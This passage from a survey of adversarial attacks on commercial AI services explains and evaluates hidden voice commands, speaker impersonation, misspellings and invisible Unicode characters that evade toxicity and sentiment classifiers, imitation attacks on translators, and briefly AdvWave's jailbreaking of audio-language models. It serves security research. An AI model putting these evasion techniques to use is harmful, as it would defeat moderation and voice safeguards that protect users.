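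Commercial services return a transcript, and some add a confidence score. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) used this limited output to train a surrogate model. They then used the model to create songs with hidden commands that worked on services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon.

Training a surrogate in the obvious way had taken about 5,100 queries to Google's service, and only 25% of the recordings that fooled the surrogate also fooled the service. On simple images of digits, Papernot and colleagues had reached a success rate of over 90% with 800 queries. A speech recogniser has more stages to imitate than an image classifier, including one that models sounds and another that models likely word sequences.

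Chen and colleagues made two changes. First, they trained the surrogate mainly on speech relevant to the attack. They used a text-to-speech program to read out the target commands, varied the recordings and collected the service's responses. Second, they paired this small surrogate with a larger public recogniser from Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit. The public model covered speech in general but contained no information about the service, which the surrogate roughly imitated on a few commands. The researchers computed perturbations using both models and sent the most promising results to the service.

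This took about 1,500 queries per service, and nearly all the target commands worked on most of the services. On Amazon, however, Devil's Whisper succeeded with only four of ten commands, according to *ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a later attack. Some recordings also worked on Apple's Siri, which had no public speech service to query.

The researchers contacted the vendors and were still waiting for their responses when the paper appeared.

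### When the service returns only a transcript

Many services do not return a confidence score. Occam, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs only the final transcript. Like the image attack on the skiers, decision-only attacks on speech usually start from the target, here a recording of the command, and gradually change it into a harmless recording for as long as the service still writes the command. In the notation of Cheng and colleagues, the attacker minimises

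L = size of the perturbation, if the transcript is the target; infinity otherwise.

This function is hard to minimise because it jumps abruptly to infinity, so there is no slope to follow toward the target. The search must also adjust tens of thousands of values at once. Occam splits these values into groups, searches for improvements in one group at a time and coordinates the results. It changes how it groups them as the search goes on.

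Occam's developers claim a 100% success rate on speech and speaker recognition services from Google, Alibaba, Microsoft, Tencent, iFLYTEK and Jingdong. However, if the search starts from a recording of the command, every attempt succeeds from the outset, as in the video attack by Wei and colleagues. The success rate is then less informative than how close the final recording comes to the harmless one.

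For Occam, the average SNR was 14.23 decibels. Converting this gives

signal power / noise power = 10^(14.23 / 10) ≈ 26.5

The noise therefore has about 1/26 of the signal's power and about a fifth of its amplitude. It is fainter than in the DeepSpeech attack, but most people would probably hear it in a quiet recording of one person talking. In a song, it might pass for part of the music or for poor recording quality. These figures are averages, so the noise level varies between recordings, and some commands may need much more noise than others.

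Working without scores took many queries. Cheng and colleagues put Occam's total at around 30,000 per recording, 20 times the number that Devil's Whisper used to build a surrogate for an entire service.

### Distorting the command itself

ALIF also needs only the transcript, but it distorts the spoken command itself instead of hiding it in another recording. It distorts the command until people can no longer understand it, while checking that the service still transcribes it correctly. Earlier researchers called such recordings "hidden voice commands".

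The attacker uses Tacotron 2, a public text-to-speech model. A model of this kind first turns the text into linguistic features, lists of numbers that represent its letters and their context. It then produces a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment, and another program turns this into audio. ALIF changes the recording at two of these stages:

1. It adds a perturbation to the linguistic features and uses gradient descent to make the spectrogram as different as possible from that of the normal command. The attacker can compute this gradient because Tacotron 2 runs on their own computer.
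2. It blurs the spectrogram by weakening low frequencies, removing the very lowest and adding random noise.
3. It sends the finished recording to the service. If the transcript is still the target command, the attacker keeps that version and distorts it further, up to a fixed limit.

Cheng and colleagues argue that this works because speech recognition and speech synthesis are reverse processes. The features that Tacotron 2 uses to represent a word should resemble those that a recogniser extracts from it, so changing them affects the recogniser more directly than changing thousands of separate sound values. They don't test this explanation directly. A simpler reason for the low number of queries is that the attacker never has to estimate the service's gradient and only needs to check that the service still recognises the command.

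The researchers tested ten commands and two sentences on services from Amazon, Microsoft, iFLYTEK and Tencent. With the best of seven blurring settings, the attack worked for 46 of the 48 combinations of phrase and service (95.8%), and the average over all seven settings was about 91%. A version that sends only one query, to check the finished recording, worked about a third of the time. Half of the successful recordings for Microsoft's service also fooled the automatic subtitles in Clipchamp, Microsoft's video editor.

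The researchers had less success against Google's service, for which they could not produce high-quality attack recordings. In a separate test with 200 ordinary sentences, Google's service was the most sensitive to background noise and Amazon's was fairly robust. The researchers suggest that a recogniser that handles noise better may be more vulnerable to ALIF. This would make sense because ALIF depends on the service recognising badly distorted speech, but the evidence comes from only a handful of services.

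### What the queries cost

Cheng and colleagues cite a price of about $1,200 for 300,000 queries to Google's speech service, or 0.4 cents each. At that rate, the attacks on commercial services would cost:

| Attack | Queries | What the queries produce | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Whisper | 1,500 | A surrogate for one service, usable for many commands | $6 |
| Occam | 30,000 | One attack recording | $120 |
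| ALIF, sent as a file | 35 | One candidate recording | $0.14 |
| ALIF, played aloud | 400 | One attack recording | $1.60 |

The ALIF paper reports that ALIF is 97.7% more efficient than Devil's Whisper, based on 35 queries instead of 1,500. This comparison favors ALIF, because the 1,500 queries build a surrogate that the attacker can reuse, so ten commands would average 150 queries each. ALIF makes ten candidates for each command and keeps the best one. If each candidate takes 35 queries, as the description suggests, a command takes about 350. ALIF has the advantage of needing no confidence scores, but it may not save queries for an attacker with many commands. The fees for any of these query counts are low enough that they would deter hardly any attackers.

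An attacker may have to pay to make new recordings when the provider updates its model, as some Devil's Whisper recordings stopped working on later versions. To see whether ALIF lasts longer, the researchers made 50 to 100 working recordings for each service on October 1, 2022, and tried them again three months later. All of the Amazon recordings still worked, as did 94% of those for Tencent, 92% for Microsoft and 74% for iFLYTEK. The rates stayed the same until the last test, on January 16, 2023. The researchers did not know what the companies had changed in the meantime, so the Amazon recordings may have kept working because the model stayed the same. Testing Occam's recordings over the same three months would have given a fairer comparison.

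ALIF also survives resampling better than Occam. In the Occam paper's tests, reducing the recordings to 12,000 samples a second and then restoring the original rate made the attack fail completely. About 39% of ALIF's recordings still worked after the same treatment, and 20% worked after a reduction to 8,000. ALIF's changes lie mostly in the frequencies that carry speech, so a provider can't remove them as easily without harming ordinary recordings. A filter that cut everything below 500 hertz was more effective than resampling and left 14% of ALIF's recordings working.

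### Playing commands through the air

Voice assistants receive sound through a microphone, so an attacker has to play the recording near the device. The attacker also can't usually submit thousands of test recordings to a smart speaker. Devil's Whisper and ALIF instead prepare recordings using the speech service of the company that makes the assistant, assuming that the assistant uses a similar recogniser.

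Chen and colleagues report that 98% of their target commands worked on Google Assistant, Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana. They counted a recording as successful if the device carried out the command at least twice in up to 30 plays. A recording that works on one play in ten would have an 82% chance of passing that test. This standard is reasonable for an attacker who has hidden a speaker in the room and can keep trying. It is much less informative about a song broadcast once on the radio, which is one of the paper's scenarios.

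To prepare ALIF for over-the-air playback, the attacker adds white noise to each candidate and keeps only those that the service recognises both with and without the noise. The search uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves each candidate toward the best version it has found so far and the best version any candidate has found. It runs 20 candidates for ten rounds, with two queries per candidate in each round, for a total of 400 queries.

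With the best settings, 81% of the recordings worked on the four speech services when played 15 centimetres from a microphone. Success required a correct transcript from at least one of three plays. On voice assistants, where each recording had ten tries, the best rates were 80% for Echo and 58% for Cortana. The researchers then tested seven recordings at greater distances. With one of their three loudspeakers, the results were:

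| Distance | Echo, bedroom | Cortana, bedroom | Echo, meeting room | Cortana, meeting room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 50 cm | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 1 m | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| 2 m | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Cheng and colleagues suspect that stronger echoes in the meeting room caused the difference, since they had not prepared the recordings for them. With seven recordings per cell, each success changes the rate by 14 percentage points, but the rate clearly drops with distance. An attacker would need a loudspeaker almost touching the device for most of these commands to work reliably.

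NI-Occam ("NI" for "non-interactive"), a separate attack by Occam's developers, is a zero-query attack on voice assistants, so the company has no test queries to notice. It combines a perturbation with model inversion, which works backwards from a given model output to the kind of input associated with it. The recording then has to transfer to the real device.

NI-Occam succeeds less often than Occam, which has a 100% success rate. Cheng and colleagues give NI-Occam a 60% success rate on Cortana at 15 centimetres and an average of 50% across Cortana and Echo. These rates are still high for a targeted attack without any feedback, although a voice assistant may listen for a limited set of commands, which would make some phrases easier to trigger.

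### What listeners notice

In the listening test for Devil's Whisper, participants recruited online heard songs with hidden commands. None could identify a command after hearing a song once, and none could identify "Okay Google, navigate to my home" even after hearing it twice. This is good evidence that the commands were hard to understand, but a listener might still notice that the song sounded distorted.

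The demonstration page for *Devil's Whisper* warns that people hear the commands more easily once they know the words, and suggests playing the songs to someone who doesn't. A household that had heard about such an attack might therefore be harder to fool than the participants were.

The evidence for ALIF is weaker. Twenty volunteers listened to 32 recordings, rated how understandable they were from 0 to 4 and tried to transcribe them. The average rating was 1, meaning a few parts were understandable, and the average WER was 80%. But only five volunteers were native English speakers. Their average rating was 1.7 and their WER was 55%, so they got nearly half the words right. The reviewers who accepted the paper called the study insufficient, and several found the recordings "easily intelligible".

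The researchers also tested intelligibility with different blurring settings from the ones that gave the best success rates. This makes little difference for recordings sent as files, because the settings in the listening test still gave a success rate of 92%. It matters more for recordings played over the air, where only about half worked on the four services with those settings, compared with 81% at the best settings. Nobody knows how many listeners would have understood the more successful recordings.

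ALIF depends on people not understanding the command. If a listener can make out "unlock the door", the recording is just a strange-sounding voice saying those words, and the recogniser has transcribed it correctly. With Occam or Devil's Whisper, a listener who notices some noise still hears something different from what the service transcribes.

### Passing as another speaker

Speaker recognition systems compare a voice with one or more enrolled speakers, whose voices they have stored. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, a different group from the one behind Devil's Whisper, distinguish three tasks:

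- **Verification** has one enrolled speaker and accepts or rejects the voice. It is the natural choice for unlocking a phone.
- **Closed-set identification** always picks one of several enrolled speakers.
- **Open-set identification** picks the speaker with the highest score, but rejects the voice if that score is below a threshold θ.

How much harder a targeted attack is than a non-targeted one depends on the recognition task. Suppose an open-set system has three enrolled speakers and a threshold of 2, and it rejects an outsider's voice with scores of 0.4, 1.1 and −0.3. A non-targeted attack counts as successful if the system accepts the outsider as any enrolled speaker, so raising the second speaker's score by 0.9 is enough. To pass as the third speaker, the attacker has to raise that speaker's score by 2.3 and keep the other two scores lower. In verification, there is only one speaker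 to pass as, so the two goals are the same.

An attacker may see the scores without knowing the threshold θ, a problem that ordinary classifiers don't pose. They risk stopping before the system accepts the voice or adding more noise than necessary. FakeBob, the attack in this paper, first estimates the threshold, then uses NES to push the target speaker's score past that estimate within a fixed perturbation limit.

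FakeBob succeeded in 99% of targeted attacks on three open-source systems. On Talentedsoft, a commercial service that returned scores, it succeeded every time, using no more than 2,500 queries on average. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), a survey, points out that each recording took several minutes to make. That is too slow to impersonate someone in a live conversation, but it hardly matters for a recording prepared in advance.

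Microsoft's open-set service returned only decisions, so FakeBob relied on transfer from a surrogate trained on recordings of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. Between 34% and 68% of these attacks transferred across the open-source systems and Microsoft's service, excluding Microsoft's verification service, where the attack did much worse. This exception is important because verification is the task most like a voice login. Over the air, FakeBob worked on the open-source systems and Microsoft's open-set service.

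Occam later reported 100% success on speaker recognition services as well, using only the services' final decisions. An attacker with enough queries would therefore not need scores or a surrogate model, although the doubts about how to interpret the 100% figure also apply here.

Chen and colleagues also ran an online listening test, in which people had difficulty telling the speaker in the original recording from the speaker in the altered one. The attack therefore made the system identify a different speaker, while most people still heard the same one. As with the hidden commands, this does not show that the added noise was inaudible.

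More recent attackers can start with an artificial copy of the victim's voice. Some voice logins also use an anti-spoofing model to detect such copies, so the attacker must fool both systems. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes several black-box attempts. SiFDetectCracker, from 2023, changes only silence and background noise, because some detectors rely on those parts of the recording. It succeeded more than 80% of the time but needed many queries. Another attack, SMIA, alters inaudible frequency regions of an artificial voice and is meant to fool both the voice check and the detector. A detector has only two outputs, "real" and "fake", so the targeted and non-targeted goals are again the same for someone submitting a fake voice.

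### Newer recognisers and audio-language models

Several studies from 2026 follow ALIF in changing how speech is represented inside a model instead of adding noise to the finished recording. In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) use a text-to-speech model to create speech that a recogniser gets wrong. Their method, GATAS, blends the model's internal representations of speech sounds and searches for blends that change the transcript's meaning but still sound natural. They report a 98% success rate and less distortion than the methods they compared it with, and they support the claim about sound quality with listening tests. GATAS is non-targeted, so its 98% is not comparable with ALIF's 95.8% for chosen phrases.

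*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes a non-targeted, zero-query attack. A public encoder E turns the recording x into features, the attacker adds a perturbation δ, and a vocoder V, a program that turns features into sound, rebuilds the recording:

altered recording = V(E(x) + δ)

The attacker chooses δ to cause as many errors as possible in a surrogate model and relies on the attack transferring to the target service. Since the vocoder rebuilds the whole recording, the perturbation becomes part of the voice. That should make it harder for a defence to filter out, but it also makes a value-by-value comparison of the original and perturbed recordings a poor measure of how different they sound.

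These methods have advanced faster than the tests on live services. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), another study of attacks on speech recognition, used public recordings and models and states that it attacked no deployed system. *EvilHarmony*, a demonstration page, presents recordings aimed at six commercial services, including those of Alibaba and Tencent, but it is undated and so doesn't show whether current versions are vulnerable. No known study has repeated the Devil's Whisper, Occam or ALIF tests on a 2025 or 2026 version of a commercial service, although one may exist. ALIF supports the earlier finding that targeted attacks on Microsoft, Tencent and iFLYTEK are possible, but it used a different method, so it doesn't confirm Occam's success rate or sound quality.

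Audio-language models, which join a language model to an audio encoder, make the attacker's goals less clear-cut. These models can answer questions about a recording or follow spoken instructions, so a targeted attacker might want a particular answer or action. If many different wordings would do, the attack could be easier than forcing one exact transcript. An attacker may also want the model to answer a request it would normally refuse, and AdvWave (2024) is an attack of this kind. Compression is still an obstacle when the sound reaches the model through a call or an uploaded file, and *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) deals with attacks designed to survive it.

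## Toxicity scoring, sentiment analysis and translation services

Attacks on text services use edits such as misspellings, synonyms and extra spaces, which are meant to preserve the meaning for a reader. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that having people check every altered text is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore usually rely on measures they can compute, such as edit distance, which counts the characters an attacker adds, removes or replaces.

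A tiny edit can have a large effect because many of these models process text as words or word fragments, called tokens, rather than as letters. Software splits the text into tokens and looks up each one in a fixed dictionary to get the numbers the model receives. If the dictionary contains "idiot" but not "idiiot", the model receives the numbers for either an unknown word or several unrelated fragments, even though a person can read the misspelling almost as easily as the original.

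### Misspelled insults and the Perspective API

In February 2017, Google and its Jigsaw unit launched Perspective, a service that scores a comment's toxicity from 0% to 100%. They trained it on millions of comments that panels of ten people had rated. They define a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave the discussion.

The University of Washington team behind the video attack tried the demonstration website on February 24. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, altered nine of the site's own sample phrases. They put a dot inside the insult, doubled a letter, swapped two letters or spaced the letters out. Separately, they left the spelling alone and negated the phrase. Four of the nine were:

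| Original phrase | Original score | Misspelled insult | Negated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% ("stuipd") | 83% |
| "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" | 80% | 13% ("mo.ron") | 65% |
| "If they voted for Hilary they are idiots" | 90% | 12% ("id.iots") | 81% |
| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts" | 86% | 2% ("st.upid") | 74% |

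Across the nine phrases, the average toxicity score fell from 85% to 14% with misspellings, but only to 76% with negation. The score apparently depended much more on whether a known insult was present than on the sentence's meaning. A few negated phrases could still seem rude, so the correct average isn't zero, but it should be well below 76%.

Perspective scored most random or misspelled words at 34%. It was fairly robust to random changes to an insult, so an attacker might have to try several misspellings to find one that worked. But a misspelling that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an attacker could build a list of them and reuse it without further queries, much as the video attacker could reuse the sampling rule.

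The evidence is nine phrases tested on one day, with no success rate, query count or test with readers. Hosseini and colleagues didn't search for the lowest possible scores, so a more persistent attacker might have done better. The service returned a single score, which an attacker can only push up or down, so the targeted and non-targeted goals are hard to tell apart.

Google kept changing Perspective, and *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) says the service improved greatly in response to early criticism. It also discusses a different weakness, high scores for harmless comments that mention race, religion or gender. In 2022, Google's researchers reported strong results from an updated model. In *Critical Perspectives* (2023), Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins tested Perspective on a new set of difficult sentences and still found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxic language.

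Perspective API will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate toxicity tool. By 2021, it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to the technology news site OODA Loop. Researchers have also used it to measure toxicity, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for that kind of research.

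### Choosing the words and the edits automatically

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, automated the search for damaging edits and tried it on a range of commercial services. The attacker needs the confidence score for the text's current label. The black-box version has three steps:

1. **Rank the sentences.** The attacker submits each sentence separately and discards those that get a different label from the whole text. The rest go in order of their scores, highest first.
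2. **Rank the words.** The attacker removes one word at a time and measures how far the score falls. If F(x) is the score of the text x for its current label, the importance of word w is F(x) − F(x without w).
3. **Edit the words in order of importance.** For each word, the attacker tries up to five edits and keeps the one that lowers the score most. The attack ends when the label changes, and fails if the text becomes too different from the original.

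The five edits are inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a character that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard, and replacing the word with one of similar meaning. Deletions and swaps leave the first and last letters in place.

Suppose a service scores "The ending was awful" as 95% negative. Removing "ending" lowers the score to 93%, while removing "awful" lowers it to 40%, so the attacker edits "awful". If "awfu1" gives 48%, "awul" gives 45% and "aw ful" gives 35%, the attacker chooses the extra space because it lowers the score most, and the service now classifies the review as positive.

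To check that the meaning survives, TextBugger uses another model to turn the original and altered texts into lists of numbers, then computes their cosine similarity. The attack fails if the similarity drops to 0.8 or less. The reliability of this check depends on the model used. Li and colleagues had a related problem when choosing synonyms. Some widely used word representations place "worst" close to "better", so the team switched to another set.

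The researchers used two collections of film reviews to test sentiment services. The reviews averaged 216 words in one collection and 32 in the other. The results for the four largest providers were:

| Service | Long reviews: success rate (words changed) | Short reviews: success rate (words changed) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 70.1% (1.9%) | 86.9% (3.8%) |
| IBM Watson | 97.1% (8.6%) | 98.8% (4.6%) |
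| Microsoft Azure | 100% (5.7%) | 96.8% (4.2%) |
| Amazon AWS | 100% (1.2%) | 95.7% (4.8%) |

Changing about three words in a 216-word review was enough to flip the sentiment label from Amazon's service. In one example, the attacker replaced one letter each in "Unfortunately" and "terrible" with look-alikes and split "weak" into "wea k", which changed the label from 100% negative to 89% positive.

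Toxicity services were harder to fool. TextBugger succeeded 60.1% of the time on Perspective, changing about three words in an average comment, and 82.1% of the time on ParallelDots, a smaller commercial service. DeepWordBug, an earlier attack that picks its edits at random, succeeded 33.5% of the time on Perspective while changing more words. Some of the services were not very accurate even without an attack, which makes their failures less informative; ParallelDots, for example, classified only 54.5% of the unaltered short reviews correctly.

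Li and colleagues report the time per attack, from 5 seconds on Amazon to 99 seconds on IBM for long reviews, but not the number of queries, which can be roughly estimated from the steps above. A single-sentence review of 32 words takes one query for the sentence, 32 for the removals and about five for each edited word, for a total of about 43 if two edits are enough. A long review would take around 300. At Google's 2022 price of $2.50 for 10,000 sentiment queries, the short review would cost about one cent and the long one about eight.

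An attacker can avoid even these queries by preparing the text on a surrogate model. Texts that fooled one of three local models also fooled the sentiment services 14.5% to 39.5% of the time and Perspective 23% to 38% of the time. These rates are much lower than the direct attack's, but an attacker with many comments to post might accept that most of them will fail.

All these attacks were non-targeted. The paper explains how to adapt the method to target a chosen label but doesn't test this. With only two labels, such as toxic and non-toxic, a targeted attack would be the same as a non-targeted one.

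Running the altered texts through Microsoft's spelling checker before submitting them cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 20.8% for long reviews on Amazon's service, and from 60.1% to 35.6% on Perspective. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the substituted synonyms, since they are correctly spelled words. The companies told the researchers that they would fix the weaknesses in their next versions.

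### Whether readers still get the meaning

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that these edits preserve meaning. Li and colleagues showed 297 people recruited online 500 original texts and 500 altered texts that had fooled a classifier, and asked them to judge whether each text was positive or negative, or toxic or not. The participants gave 95.5% of the originals the expected label, and 94.9% of the altered texts the same label as before the attack. When asked to mark suspicious words, they found only 30% of the attacker's edits, compared with 38% of the mistakes already in the texts.

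This is good evidence that the edits leave the overall verdict intact, but not that they preserve the rest of the meaning. One of TextBugger's published synonym substitutions changes "hell" to "helled", which keeps a comment rude though nobody would write it. Someone who only wants to get an insult past a filter can accept this, but it would be more serious in a text whose details mattered, such as a contract.

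Research on reading also suggests that people cope well with small changes in spelling. *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) cites studies going back to 1976 in which readers coped well with jumbled letters inside words. It treats changes to whole words or sentences as perceptible, so a synonym may be harder to defend as a "small" edit than a typing error. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) replaced letters with similar-looking ones and found that this affected people only mildly, if at all, but substantially reduced the accuracy of language models.

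*ReinforceBug* (2021) is much more critical of TextBugger. In its tests, TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average and damaged 97.67% of the web links in a set of tweets. A reader may recognise a misspelled link, but the link no longer works. *ReinforceBug* concludes that TextBugger's success rate is overstated because many of its "successful" texts break reasonable limits.

The 59% is hard to reconcile with the 1% to 9% of words that TextBugger changed in the sentiment tests. *ReinforceBug* presents a competing attack and uses different datasets, including emails and tweets, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The reader study covered only film reviews and Wikipedia comments, so its 94.9% may not hold for other kinds of text.

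The edits also differ from those people make to evade a filter. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) notes that attacks like TextBugger start from a guess about a model's weaknesses rather than from observed writing, and offers a database of misspellings that people have used.

### Imitating a translation service

A translator returns a whole sentence, usually without the confidence score that TextBugger needs to rank words. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) avoided the need for this score in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* by training a surrogate model on the outputs of production translators from Google, Bing and Systran.

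Researchers ran about 4.5 million English sentences from a public dataset through Google, Bing and Systran, and trained a model to reproduce each service's German translations. They evaluated the models with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. On a standard test, Google scored 32.0 and its imitation scored 31.5. The imitations of Bing and Systran came just as close to the originals.

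The researchers also compared each imitation's output directly with the original service's, because two equally good translators can still make different mistakes, and the BLEU scores were between 65.6 and 69.0. Two models they had trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other, though on a different translation task. The imitations therefore seem to have learned some of the services' particular tendencies.

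The attacker has full access to the imitation, including its gradient, and uses this to choose replacement tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers e. If g is the gradient of the attacker's loss (a measure of how far the output is from the goal), then replacing e with e′ changes the loss by approximately

(e′ − e) · g

Suppose g = (2, −1) and the current token is at (1, 1). Replacing it with a token at (0, 1) gives (−1, 0) · (2, −1) = −2, while one at (1, 2) gives (0, 1) · (2, −1) = −1, so the first looks better. These values only approximate the change in loss, because replacing a token is a jump rather than a small step. The attacker therefore runs the 50 most promising replacements through the imitation, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats.

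### Chosen mistranslations and broken translations

Wallace and colleagues used this method for several attacks, two of them clearly targeted. In a "targeted flip", the attacker chooses a word in the translation and its replacement. In one example, an English speaker says that it is over 100°F and calls for help. When the researchers changed "100" to "102", Google's German translation gave the temperature as 22°C, which is pleasant weather.

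In the other attack, "malicious nonsense", the attacker starts with a threatening sentence and keeps garbling it as long as the translation stays the same. It resembles ALIF, the speech attack that distorts a command until people can't understand it.

The researchers tested both on 200 sentences. They give the share of attacks that worked on the imitation and the share of those that then transferred to the real service. Multiplying the two gives the overall success rate:

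| Service | Flips: worked on imitation | Flips: transferred | Flips: overall | Nonsense: worked on imitation | Nonsense: transferred | Nonsense: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% | 88.0% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% | 90.5% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% | 91.0% | 11.0% | 10% |

At a success rate between 10% and 19%, an attacker would need about five to ten queries to find a sentence that works, since checking each prepared sentence on the real service takes one query and the attacker can discard failures.

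When the researchers attacked a translator trained on ordinary public data instead of the imitation model, only 8.8% of the attacks transferred to Google, about half the rate for the imitation model.

In a purely non-targeted attack, the attacker looks for a phrase that ruins the translation of any sentence it follows. Adding the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times gave Systran's translations a BLEU score of 5.46 against its earlier output, meaning the two had almost nothing in common. Adding seven random tokens gave scores of about 60. These scores can't be compared directly with the targeted success rates, because BLEU measures average damage rather than the share of attacks that succeed. The researchers tried the attack on only one service.

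Another phrase made Bing drop both the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 tests. This is closer to a targeted attack, because the attacker wants one particular result, a translation that omits the end of the message. Someone monitoring messages through a translator would see only the harmless beginning. A phrase like this also works on new sentences without more computation, which probably makes it the most practical of the four.

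None of the attacks was tested with human readers, and the evidence that they preserve meaning is weak. In the flips, the attacker could not insert the desired word or a synonym for it, but any other replacement could still change what the English says. The nonsense attack changed only about a third of the tokens. In one published example, the garbled English still contains "tobobombier the Laaand", and Google translated the sentence as a threat to bomb the country, which a reader might well guess too.

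### What the imitation costs

The training sentences contain about 641 million characters. At Google's 2020 price of $20 per million characters, translating them would cost $12,803, while Bing offered a $6,000 monthly subscription that covered them. The paper's headline estimate of as little as $10 assumes that the attacker collects translations from a free demonstration page. At five seconds per sentence, this takes 6,207 hours of computer time, which the researchers price at $0.0016 an hour.

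The $10 figure depends on the provider letting one customer make millions of free requests, and it excludes the cost of training the model. Even an attacker who pays the official price gets an imitation model they can use for any number of sentences. The researchers reported the weaknesses to all three companies. The published examples worked in April 2020.

They also tested a defence on their own models, in which the service sometimes returns a slightly different translation, chosen to mislead anyone training an imitation. At its strongest, the defence reduced the transfer of nonsense attacks from 38% to 27%. Some transfer would remain in any case, since 11.5% of attacks transferred between two translators trained on separate halves of a dataset, without any imitation.

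### Characters that people cannot see

Misspellings and garbled words are at least visible. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, found ways to change a text without changing its appearance. They used Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Some of these characters are instructions for displaying text, and a language model may receive them as part of the text itself. The researchers describe four kinds of edit:

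- **Invisible characters**, such as a space with zero width, which can split a word in two for the model.
- **Homoglyphs**, or characters that look the same. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" have different numbers but usually the same shape.
- **Reorderings**, which exploit the controls for mixing right-to-left scripts such as Arabic with left-to-right ones. The stored letters are in a different order from the displayed ones.
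- **Deletions**, which add a character followed by a backspace. The display removes the character, but the model still receives it.

Such edits avoid most of the dispute about meaning because a person sees the original text. Whether they stay invisible depends on the display software, since some fonts show a symbol where others show nothing. Most programs don't copy deleted characters, so an attacker who uses deletions usually has to submit the text to the model directly.

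The attacker uses differential evolution, a search that needs no gradient, to choose where to put the edits. The search starts with 32 random placements, combines them to make new ones and keeps any that do more damage. It runs for up to ten rounds, or about 350 queries per text. The maximum number of edits is set between one and five.

Every kind of model tested was vulnerable to at least some of the edits. On IBM's open toxicity classifier, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced performance by up to 75%, but invisible characters had no effect, probably because the software discards them before the model runs. The tests of commercial services were smaller, using 50 toxic sentences for Perspective and 20 sentences each for Google Translate and Microsoft's translator. The attacks worked on all three, and texts prepared for one translator also damaged the output of the other.

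The targeted tests used open models on local computers. One model classifies a second sentence as following from a first, contradicting it or doing neither. With five edits, 80.0% of attacks produced the chosen label, and 79.6% did so when the attacker saw only the label, not the scores. These figures include the roughly one third of attempts in which the model already gave the chosen label. If all of those succeeded, the rate for the rest was still high, at about 70%. Hiding the scores barely changed the success rate, whereas in the image attacks it raised the number of queries more than two hundredfold.

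Invisible characters worked against some commercial services. *Fall of Giants* (2021), published two months before *Bad Characters*, identified 24 zero-width characters that an attacker could insert into text. According to *Invisible Threats* (2023), this attack affected tools from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft and caused Google Translate to mistranslate text. Criminals were already using the trick in late 2018, when a security company found zero-width characters in malicious web addresses that were getting past Microsoft's email filters. *Boosting Big Brother*, by Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, later used unusual encodings to manipulate Google and Bing search results.

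A provider can remove most of these characters before the text reaches the model. Homoglyphs are harder to remove because many belong to alphabets that customers legitimately use. Boucher and colleagues tried turning the text into an image and reading it back with character recognition, so that the model received roughly what a person would see. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. However, recognition errors lowered the translator's BLEU score by 6.2% on ordinary text.

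### Evidence on current models

It is unclear how well these attacks work on commercial text services in 2026. The strongest tests on live services date from 2018 to 2021, and providers have since had time to replace their models and filter unusual characters.

Recent work on local models suggests that the basic weakness persists. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested homoglyphs on a detector of machine-written text that uses RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The detector caught every unedited sample, but missed 13% when about 15 characters per text were replaced and 41% when about 60 were. More replacements made no difference. The detector performed well on paraphrased text, so it was much more sensitive to invisible character changes than to rewording.

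General-purpose language models are also taking over work that specialised classifiers used to do. On the support forum of Discourse, a maker of forum software, users who asked what would replace Perspective were advised to use general AI models for moderation. These models split text into tokens too, so unusual characters could also affect them. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applied the four kinds of invisible edit to source code and tested how well GPT models understood it. Reading code is a different task from moderating comments, though. A model that can explain a misspelled insult might still score it differently from the original. Repeating the 2017 test with a current moderation model would take only a few queries per phrase.

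## Music copyright detection

Copyright detection services compare an upload with a catalogue of known works instead of choosing a label or writing a transcript. YouTube's Content ID checks uploaded videos against recordings submitted by copyright owners, who can then control matching videos or earn money from them. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, attacked Content ID and AudioTag, a free website that identifies songs.

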